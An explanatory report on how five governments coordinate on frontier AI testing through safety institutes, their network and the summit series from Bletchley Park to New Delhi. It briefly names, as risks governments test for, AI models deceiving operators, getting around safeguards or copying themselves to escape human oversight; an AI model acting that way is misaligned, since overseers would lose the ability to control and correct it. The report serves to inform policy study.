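# International coordination on AI safety: the US, UK, EU, Australia and Canada, their safety institutes and the AI summits

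## How five governments came to coordinate on AI safety

Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and Canada have tried to align how they test and oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They work through agreements between pairs of governments and through AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that study and test advanced AI. Ten of these bodies have belonged to a network since November 2024. Political leaders also meet at a series of international summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Most of this cooperation is voluntary. The five governments all worry that a handful of companies are building systems whose abilities nobody fully understands, but they disagree about how much law is needed in response.

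### Frontier models and how governments test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a letter, where older systems did one job each. The governments at Bletchley Park used much the same definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), though they also counted narrow systems that could do comparable harm. Their definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this standard rises as models improve, governments need not redraft an agreement whenever a company releases a new one. However, the definition alone is not enough to determine whether a model slightly behind the leaders qualifies.

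An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government set out what its testers would look at first:

- whether a model makes it easier to commit cybercrime or acquire weapons;
- whether it causes wider social harm, for instance through manipulation or biased output;
- whether a determined attacker can get past its safeguards;
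- whether it has abilities that could let it slip out of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The methods range from staged attacks on a whole system to close study of a single safeguard.

The UK government promised only that evaluations would produce evidence. It warned that tests may miss the limits of what a model can do, and it said in advance that it would not call any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. A tester who gets a model to carry out an attack has shown that the model can do it, but one who fails may simply not have tried hard enough. The government's paper calls the resulting underestimate the "evaluation-capability gap".

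Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. The timing matters because a release is hard to undo. It is impossible to undo if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, since anyone can then keep a copy. Models still need testing after release because some harms show up only in the records of how people use a system.

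### Why one country's tests matter to another

Companies build most frontier models in the United States, but people use them nearly everywhere. The guest list for the testing session at Bletchley Park is only a rough guide to where developers are based. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Eight of them had their headquarters in the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent, and Mistral AI is French. None was Canadian or Australian. The Australian government, for example, therefore has to protect its citizens from the failures of products that companies design, train and test on another continent.

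The governments in that session outlined a division of labour. The government of the country where a developer works would ensure that outsiders test the model, and each government would remain responsible for protecting people who use the model in its own country. The governments planned to share test results with the countries where a company will deploy the model, so far as they can do this "safely, securely and appropriately". That is a large qualification, because governments are most reluctant to share results about weapons or cyberattacks, which are also the results their partners most need.

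Without shared results, a government can rely on the developer's claims or run its own tests. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, argued against relying on developers because they were "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best models fastest. The UK government added that companies' tests followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results.

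Running its own tests also requires a country to have specialists and access to the model, which the company may refuse. Tests for national security risks require secret knowledge as well, such as how weapons work, and the UK government argued that only states could do them for that reason. A country with few developers and little leverage over a firm in California may well learn more from a partner's tests than from making its own demands of the company. But a partner's results are useful only to people who know how the partner obtained them. According to the UK government's statement, the participants therefore plan to work towards shared testing methods and, in due course, shared standards.

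### Five governments without a bloc

No organisation has exactly these five as its members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership whose fifth member is New Zealand. The European Union has 27 member states and its own legislature. The Bletchley Declaration lists it as a participant alongside six of its own member states (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain). The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada are also members of the G7, the group of large advanced economies whose leaders discussed AI in May 2023. The EU takes part in G7 meetings, but Australia is not a member.

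What the five bring is unequal in kind as well as in size:

- The United States has most of the developers, and so the most direct legal hold over them.
- The United Kingdom brings testing expertise, which it began to build inside government in 2023 with a body called the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- The European Union brings law. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported in June 2023 that the European Parliament was about to vote on the proposed AI Act, a common legal framework for AI that has since become law.
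- Canada brings research. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, founded the Mila institute in Quebec, and the UK chose him to lead the writing of an international scientific report on advanced AI.
- Australia brings the position of a country that mostly uses frontier models and has little say in how companies make them, which is the position of most countries in the world.

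The five also do nearly all of this with other governments. From the first week, a broad group agreed that the risks existed, and a narrower one, mostly American allies, planned to test for them together. The broad group was the 28 countries and the EU that joined the declaration at Bletchley Park. It included China, which does not appear among the participants in the testing session there. Eleven governments took part in that session: the five, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

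### The warnings and the first summit

The coordination grew out of a few months of public alarm about AI. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. Yoshua Bengio was an early signatory, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

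On 30 May a second warning came from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this one too, along with his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

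The March letter called for an immediate halt, with a minimum length and a technical threshold. The one-sentence May statement called only for the matter to be treated as urgent, which made it far easier for a government to adopt and easier for a chief executive to sign.

On 7 June, the day Sunak met President Biden in Washington, his government announced in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that it would gather countries, companies and researchers that autumn to agree on safety measures for the most serious risks. The announcement cited the experts' warning of the week before. It also praised the size of Britain's AI industry and welcomed the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the government was also hoping to attract business from the start.

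In his speech of 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction sentence in full. He said that people need not lose sleep over such risks now and that some experts thought they would never materialise, but that the consequences would be grave enough to require action. He proposed building the capacity within government to test models, not a pause. He announced a British AI Safety Institute, promised to make its work available to other countries, and proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. He also defended inviting China, arguing that a serious strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers.

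The Biden administration announced a US AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, according to *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute would evaluate the most advanced models and work with similar institutes in allied countries, including the UK's, to "align and coordinate" their efforts. The UK launched its institute the next day by turning the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent organisation, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) that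 June.

### The summit series

The Bletchley Park summit became the first in a series because the participants agreed on the next hosts at the event, as the UK government (2023) announced on the opening day. At the start of the second summit, in Seoul, the United States turned the idea of cooperating institutes into a plan for a global network, which the Department of Commerce set out in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

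Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after in 2028. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, offered Geneva as the 2027 location during the New Delhi summit (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The UAE will also co-chair the Geneva meeting (Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2026). The Swiss communications office BAKOM gives the dates and venue in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants a joint declaration in Geneva that governments would develop further in 2028, according to the newspaper Blick (2026).

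| Date | Place | Host | Official name | Best-known text or body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
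| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | AI Impact Summit | Seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Joint declaration (planned) |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | Artificial Intelligence Summit | Further work on the Geneva declaration (planned) |

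Only the first summit had "safety" in its title, and later summits had a wider agenda. The participating governments do not always agree. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, while Australia, Canada and the European Commission endorsed it.

### Coordination, regulation and treaties

Coordination means that governments align actions that each takes under its own authority. Each government still decides what to test, what to publish and whom to tell, and can stop at any time. Under regulation, by contrast, a legislature or public authority sets rules that bind companies and can punish those that break them. A treaty binds states to one another under international law once they ratify it.

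The Bletchley testing plan is a loose form of coordination. The governments "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to work with one another "as appropriate". The companies' side was just as loose. The Jersey Evening Post, in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*, described the deal as voluntary and reported Sunak's view that "binding requirements" would probably have to come. A week earlier he had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The two remarks are compatible if testing is the way to find out what the law should contain. The weakness is that, until such a law exists, a company can keep its model from the testers without breaking any promise that a court would enforce.

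A government can coordinate with others and regulate at the same time. The EU joined the testing plan while it was still negotiating the AI Act. The UK chose not to rush to legislate, but it expected its institute's findings to inform later rules. Switzerland is more reluctant to regulate. Rösti told Blick that he did not want to stifle innovation, and he would leave most guidelines and standards to the companies.

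Switzerland has signed a treaty on AI, the convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention covers matters such as respect for human rights and a ban on discrimination. No treaty obliges the five governments to test frontier models or to share the results with one another.

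## What an AI safety institute is, and how the five differ

No treaty obliges the five governments to test frontier models, so coordination depends heavily on the bodies that do the testing. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that does not regulate. Its staff report their findings, and ministers, regulators or the companies decide how to respond.

### Where the definition comes from

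*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) derives much the same definition from the British, American and Japanese institutes, which appeared between November 2023 and February 2024. It describes these institutes as "technical government institutions" without regulatory powers. Its definition also requires a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and excludes any body responsible for all of a government's work on AI.

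Each part of the definition has practical consequences. An institute inside government probably has more leverage than a private evaluator when negotiating access to a model, because the company knows the government could pass a law. Other agencies may also give it sensitive information that they would keep from outsiders. The emphasis on technical work helped the British and American institutes recruit some of the field's most influential researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop the idea of making AI systems safer by having them debate each other.

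The lack of regulatory power kept the institutes small and quick, according to Araujo and colleagues, and spared them some political trouble. But it also means that an institute has to ask a company for its model, and the company can refuse. Institute staff therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test. Some critics worried as early as 2024 that this closeness could affect the institutes' impartiality.

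Evaluation is central to the work of all the institutes, but not all of them develop new tests. In 2024 the British and American institutes were the most likely to do so. Japan's institute had said it would not do research and development, and planned to use what its partners produced. Araujo and colleagues thought the EU and Canada might do the same, given their resources, specialists and access to companies. By then only the UK had published substantial work on specific evaluations.

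The UK has since spread its methods by giving away Inspect, its software framework for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Using the same software removes one reason for two institutes' results to differ, though it is not enough to make them comparable.

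The safety condition no longer works well. The British and American governments have both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names as they turned towards security and, in the American case, commerce. US CAISI changed its name again in October 2026 and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If the definition required a safety mandate, we would have to check after every change of government whether an institute still qualified. Without that condition, the definition could admit a body that tests models mainly to see which country is ahead. US CAISI does some of this, but it still tests for the cyber, biological and chemical dangers that its partners want to know about.

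### The five bodies in 2026

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Money and staff | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None | Yes, if companies agree; interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026 |
| US CAISI | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | About $10 million a year; around a dozen staff in 2024 | None | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
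| EU AI Office | First half of 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set it up | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Powers cover providers of models on the EU market |
| Canadian institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None | Only by agreement |
| Australian institute | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | None | Only by agreement |

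The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, and its website still describes it as a research organisation within that department. Ministers announced in *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet of 22 July, that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and that other departments would take over the science department's functions. Two months later, the Cabinet Office published the notice of a senior appointment, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which fits the move.

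On 30 November, when the institute's directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the website still showed the old department's name, probably because nobody had updated it. Some descriptions place the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which the government created in the same reorganisation to house 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Either way, the institute is now part of the centre of government.

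The institute's work that autumn reflected its new position. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, which briefed him on the growing risks of AI. He also offered its expertise to other countries that want help with the safety of frontier models, and tasked it with publishing details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, a group of large economies.

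The American testers may be moving in the same direction. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reports that the Trump administration was planning in October 2026 to move three of US CAISI's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. US CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had already resigned three months after taking over in April, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who leads the Commerce Department office that oversees US CAISI, became acting director. Testers who work close to decision-makers should get results to them faster, but may find it harder to report something their political superiors do not want to hear.

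UK AISI and US CAISI differ more in their mandates than in their methods. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, a page by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, US CAISI is the main government contact for companies that want to test and study their commercial systems. Its mandate also includes making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security.

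As part of its mandate, US CAISI also examines adversaries' AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is also expected to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help secure American dominance of international standards. Partner governments can still learn from its evaluations, but they should keep in mind that it also promotes American industry.

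UK AISI has far more money than its American counterpart. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million and the American one's at $10 million, which makes the British budget more than six times as large even before converting pounds to dollars. The column also says the British government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at that rate. These figures are not from official accounts. The American figure matches the one Araujo and colleagues gave for 2024/25, so either the budget has not changed or the columnist used an old number. The British government has since promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

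The Canadian and Australian institutes have even less money. Their budgets work out to C$10 million and about A$7.5 million a year, in currencies worth less than the US dollar. The EU AI Office's €46.5 million is for setting up a body that also has to regulate, so it is a poor guide to how much the EU spends on testing.

The United States can bring more to a test than US CAISI's small budget suggests. US CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations, and it works with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. According to NIST's 2024 fact sheet on the launch of the institutes' international network, by November 2024 the American institute was leading a taskforce on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security. Its experts came from those departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Few other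 governments could assemble such a group, however well they funded their institutes.

UK AISI and US CAISI both examine models before release, but neither can require companies to allow it. CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express. UK AISI says it has had "priority access to top models", but in September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days.

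The British government has not responded by giving the institute legal powers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. She said the measures that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that autumn contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but until he does, a British tester's access depends on the companies and, as September showed, on the government of the country where most of them are based.

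### Bodies at the edge of the definition

The EU AI Office is a government body with technical staff, but it is also a regulator and can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Araujo and colleagues therefore classed it separately from the first institutes and stressed that its mandate was much broader. They also noted that it had an AI safety unit, treated evaluations as a core activity, held technical talks with the American institute and represented the EU among the institutes.

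The EU AI Office is best described as a regulator that also does an institute's work. It can punish a company whose model it tests, which UK AISI cannot do, so companies may cooperate less openly with the Office even when the two bodies want to run the same test. But a regulator can demand documents that an institute could only request. The Office's powers apply to providers of models on the European market, so they do not obviously guarantee it access to a model before release.

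Canada's institute fits the definition more easily. It shares the acronym CAISI with the American body and is part of the ministry for innovation, science and economic development. It works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research organisation outside the ministry. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought it looked similar to the first institutes, but the government had published almost nothing about it by then.

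Australia joined the Network in November 2024 but did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025. In the meantime, it could take part in international work on AI safety without one. For example, its national science agency was investing A$2.2 million a year in research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

Australia has also kept testing apart from lawmaking. In July 2026 the government created a separate office to design and legislate a national AI standard, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The standard will include copyright protection and mandatory energy and water requirements for large data centres. The Australian institute, which is in the industry department, can therefore remain a technical body.

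Kenya is the most doubtful case. The Network's founding statement refers to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which allows a country to join by giving the task to part of its government without founding an institute. Kenya joined on this basis, but it had announced few details of what its office would do. A government mandate makes an office part of the state, but neither the mandate nor membership of the Network shows that the office has the staff to test anything.

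France created its Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), or National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. It is a state body that does technical evaluation and does not regulate. It clearly fits the definition of an institute except for the requirement of a safety mandate. Araujo and colleagues, writing before INESIA existed, treated France as different because its government gave more weight to innovation, and they wondered whether other countries would follow the French model. France now looks less like an exception, because the British and American governments have since moved away from the word "safety" too.

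Singapore's government gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University. The institute is a borderline case if belonging to the state means that the government owns and runs it directly, but it qualifies if the government only has to appoint it and let it speak for the country. The second reading is closer to how governments behave, since they accept one another's choice of representative.

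### The Network

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which set out their plan to connect these bodies in a network. They left founding the network for later. The same eleven governments had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley Park six months earlier.

The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, the only African member, had joined since Seoul. Germany and Italy had taken part at Seoul but did not take seats of their own, although both are members of the EU. China and India are not members.

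The founding members, writing as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), adopted a mission statement with four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with the most relevant results shared among members;
- common good practice in testing, possibly through joint exercises and an exchange of results from national tests;
- shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret test results;
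- help for countries in all regions and at all levels of development to take part in the science.

The work on interpretation matters because two institutes can run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether it is alarming. If they do, the result gives their governments no shared basis for a decision. The members did not promise to reach agreement even on interpretation. Their wording was as loose as the Bletchley testing plan's, with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" attached to each of the four areas.

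The members brought some results to San Francisco. They had agreed that a good risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of participant, repeated over time and reproducible. American, British and Singaporean experts had led a first joint test on a Meta model. The members also had a research agenda on synthetic content, with more than $11 million pledged to support it.

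That sum is an example of how the Network funds its work. Each government or foundation decided how to spend its own share, and none of the money went into a common fund. NIST listed six contributors: the United States with $3.8 million, South Korea with $1.8 million a year for four years, Australia with about $1.4 million a year, and three private funders with $4.25 million between them. The total exceeds $11 million if one counts a single year of the Korean and Australian money. The American money was for work in countries that received US development aid.

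The United States was the first chair. The members still had to discuss the details of governance and how often to meet. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

The Network's coordinator has little authority, because the Network has no treaty, no budget of its own and no power over its members. The evidence for these limits is indirect, since the founders did not list them. But they called the Network "a forum" and founded it with a joint statement, which no parliament had to ratify. Their mission statement provides for no common fund, no binding decisions and no penalty for a member that fails to take part.

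A member can therefore change its institute's purpose without asking the others, as the United States did in 2025. It can also work against another member. One task of the American body is to resist foreign regulation of American technology, and the EU AI Office, a fellow member, is one of the regulators. In September 2026 the White House obstructed UK AISI by asking companies to keep new models from it. The United States was the Network's first chair and the UK is its current coordinator, but the Network had no means of stopping the request.

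## What a summit declaration commits governments to

The summits' main documents are all declarations, which are political texts that governments endorse without taking on legal duties. A government that ignores one may be embarrassed, but it can't be taken to court for it. The Network of institutes nevertheless began as a plan in a summit text, the Seoul Statement of Intent.

Whether a text is a treaty or a declaration depends on whether the governments meant to bind themselves, not on its title. A communiqué is the statement that participants issue at the end of a meeting to tell the public what they agreed. One text can be both a communiqué and a declaration, and people use the words loosely. British ministers called the Paris text a declaration, LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) called it a communiqué, and its title calls it a statement.

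A chair's summary is the host's own account of a meeting. The UK Government issued its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) in its own name, the day after the participating countries agreed on their declaration. A host can include things that some guests would have refused to endorse, but the guests are not responsible for them. The Bletchley plan to test models before release appeared in a chair's statement of this kind, not in the declaration. The eleven governments behind the plan gave it a little more weight at Seoul by acknowledging it in a text of their own.

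Even "signing" is a loose word here, since the Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of countries "represented" and the New Delhi one with a list of countries "endorsing". New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, according to a note the UK government added to the text. Countries can easily join late because the declaration creates no duties to negotiate.

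### How a text without legal force can have effects

A declaration can set an agenda. At Bletchley Park, the governments agreed to focus on building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and on developing national policies to address them, including better evaluations and more public-sector expertise. An official seeking money for a testing team could then cite a text that her own government had endorsed.

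A declaration can also lead to a body that keeps working after the summit. The best example is the Statement of Intent, which was followed exactly six months later by the launch of the Network. This is probably the most lasting effect a declaration can have, because a body with staff and regular meetings gives officials a reason to return to the subject when ministers have lost interest.

Finally, a summit text lets other people hold a government to what it agreed. In July 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked what the government was doing to make companies keep their Seoul promises. Feryal Clark, a minister, replied that she expected them to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was discussing the matter with developers. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries the exchange under the title *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2025). Her answer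 put the government's expectation on record but did not force any company to act.

### What the texts contain

The Bletchley Declaration has the plainest language about danger. The 28 countries and the EU saw the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to cooperate more closely, support a network of scientific research and keep talking. "Resolve" was their strongest verb, where a treaty would have used "shall". They would act on the risks only "as appropriate", and each country could still choose its own policies. They set only one date, saying they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

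At Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate texts, both published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not describe any severe risk. They said they would "strive to promote cooperation" on safety research. The most concrete part of their declaration is its annex, the Statement of Intent.

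Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day, committing to define thresholds for severe AI risks. Their list omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

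The ministers gave the most precise descriptions of severe risk in any of the summit texts. They were concerned about models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and about models that might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission.

The ministers only "plan" to identify the thresholds at which a risk becomes severe. They use firmer verbs for less contentious aims. They are "committed" to supporting innovation and AI education, and they "resolve" to work together on future scientific reports.

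The Paris statement of February 2025 has 60 signatories in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025): 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted 61 in *France's AI Action Summit*. The word "risk" appears once in the statement, in a sentence about the integrity of information. The signatories did not describe any danger from advanced models, but they praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. CSIS's conclusion that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is therefore slightly too strong.

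Much of the Paris text reports what the signatories had already done. They "have launched" a platform for AI in the public interest and "have discussed" AI and energy. Their firmest promise, to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, was one they had already made at the United Nations. They listed several upcoming conferences but set themselves no deadline.

Of the summit declarations, the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the most endorsements and covers risk the least. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reported 86 countries on the day of release, while *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (Vikaspedia) gives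 91 countries and organisations, so governments probably kept joining.

The New Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. At Bletchley Park, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks and how to address them. In New Delhi, they wrote that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects". They "take note" of a charter, platform or set of principles six times, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge that something exists without approving of it.

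Officials had settled almost all of this before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which was sent to member states' delegations, contains a draft dated 10 February with the same passage on security, word for word, as the final declaration. Anyone who wanted stronger language on risk therefore had to get it agreed before the leaders arrived.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Which of the five | Severe risk | Strongest verb | Dated deliverable |
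|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | All | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Resolve" to cooperate | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | All | A "broad range of risks", none of them described as severe | "Will" include many stakeholders; "strive" on safety research | None beyond the next summit |
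| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | All | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | "Committed" on innovation and education; "plan" on thresholds | Threshold proposals and the final scientific report, both before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Australia, Canada and the EU | None described | "Reaffirmed their commitment" to a UN dialogue and panel | None |
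| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | All | None described | "Will work to foster shared understanding" | None |

### The refusal to sign in Paris

The Paris statement is the only one of these texts that the five governments did not all endorse. The United States and the United Kingdom took part in the summit but declined to sign. The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the text, though news reports covered their refusals as one story, as in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

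The British government gave its reasons for not signing on 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit. According to the German broadcaster DW, a spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. LBC reported that Downing Street also denied following the American lead. The minister Alex Norris repeated the denial the next morning in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) and said the government made decisions "based on what's best for the British people".

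MPs and peers kept asking for details. On 7 March Feryal Clark wrote that the UK had worked hard to get wording that balanced opportunity with security, but that the negotiators could not agree on every part. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: International Cooperation* (2025), she added that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effects on the workforce.

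On 29 April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words the government had wanted to remove. The minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the "precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI: Cross-sector Legislation*, 2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from Lord Effingham in a letter. She repeated the February explanation almost word for word and did not identify a disputed passage.

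The British complaint is consistent with the text, which contains nothing about national security. But a note at the top of the version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The UK had started the summits and co-hosted the second one, so it must have expected this limit.

The New Delhi declaration makes the British explanation harder to accept. A year after Paris, the UK endorsed a text with no more on national security and nothing on global governance. The government may have objected to the Paris statement because it raised governance without settling anything, and accepted the New Delhi text because it left governance out. Or Britain may not have wanted to take a different position from the United States, which also endorsed the New Delhi text. The British government has denied the second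 explanation, and the public record does not settle the question.

The US government gave no official reason for refusing to sign in Paris, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Many reports instead cite US vice president JD Vance's speech at the summit, which warned against excessive regulation. The speech is good evidence of the administration's attitude, but it does little to explain why the US rejected a statement that proposed no regulation.

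A second CSIS analysis, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance when they declined to sign. They explicitly rejected it later in 2025, at the UN Security Council.

### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day India published the declaration with the United States on the list of endorsers. According to Free Malaysia Today, India's government said it had delayed publication by a day to collect as many signatures as possible. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that China had also endorsed it.

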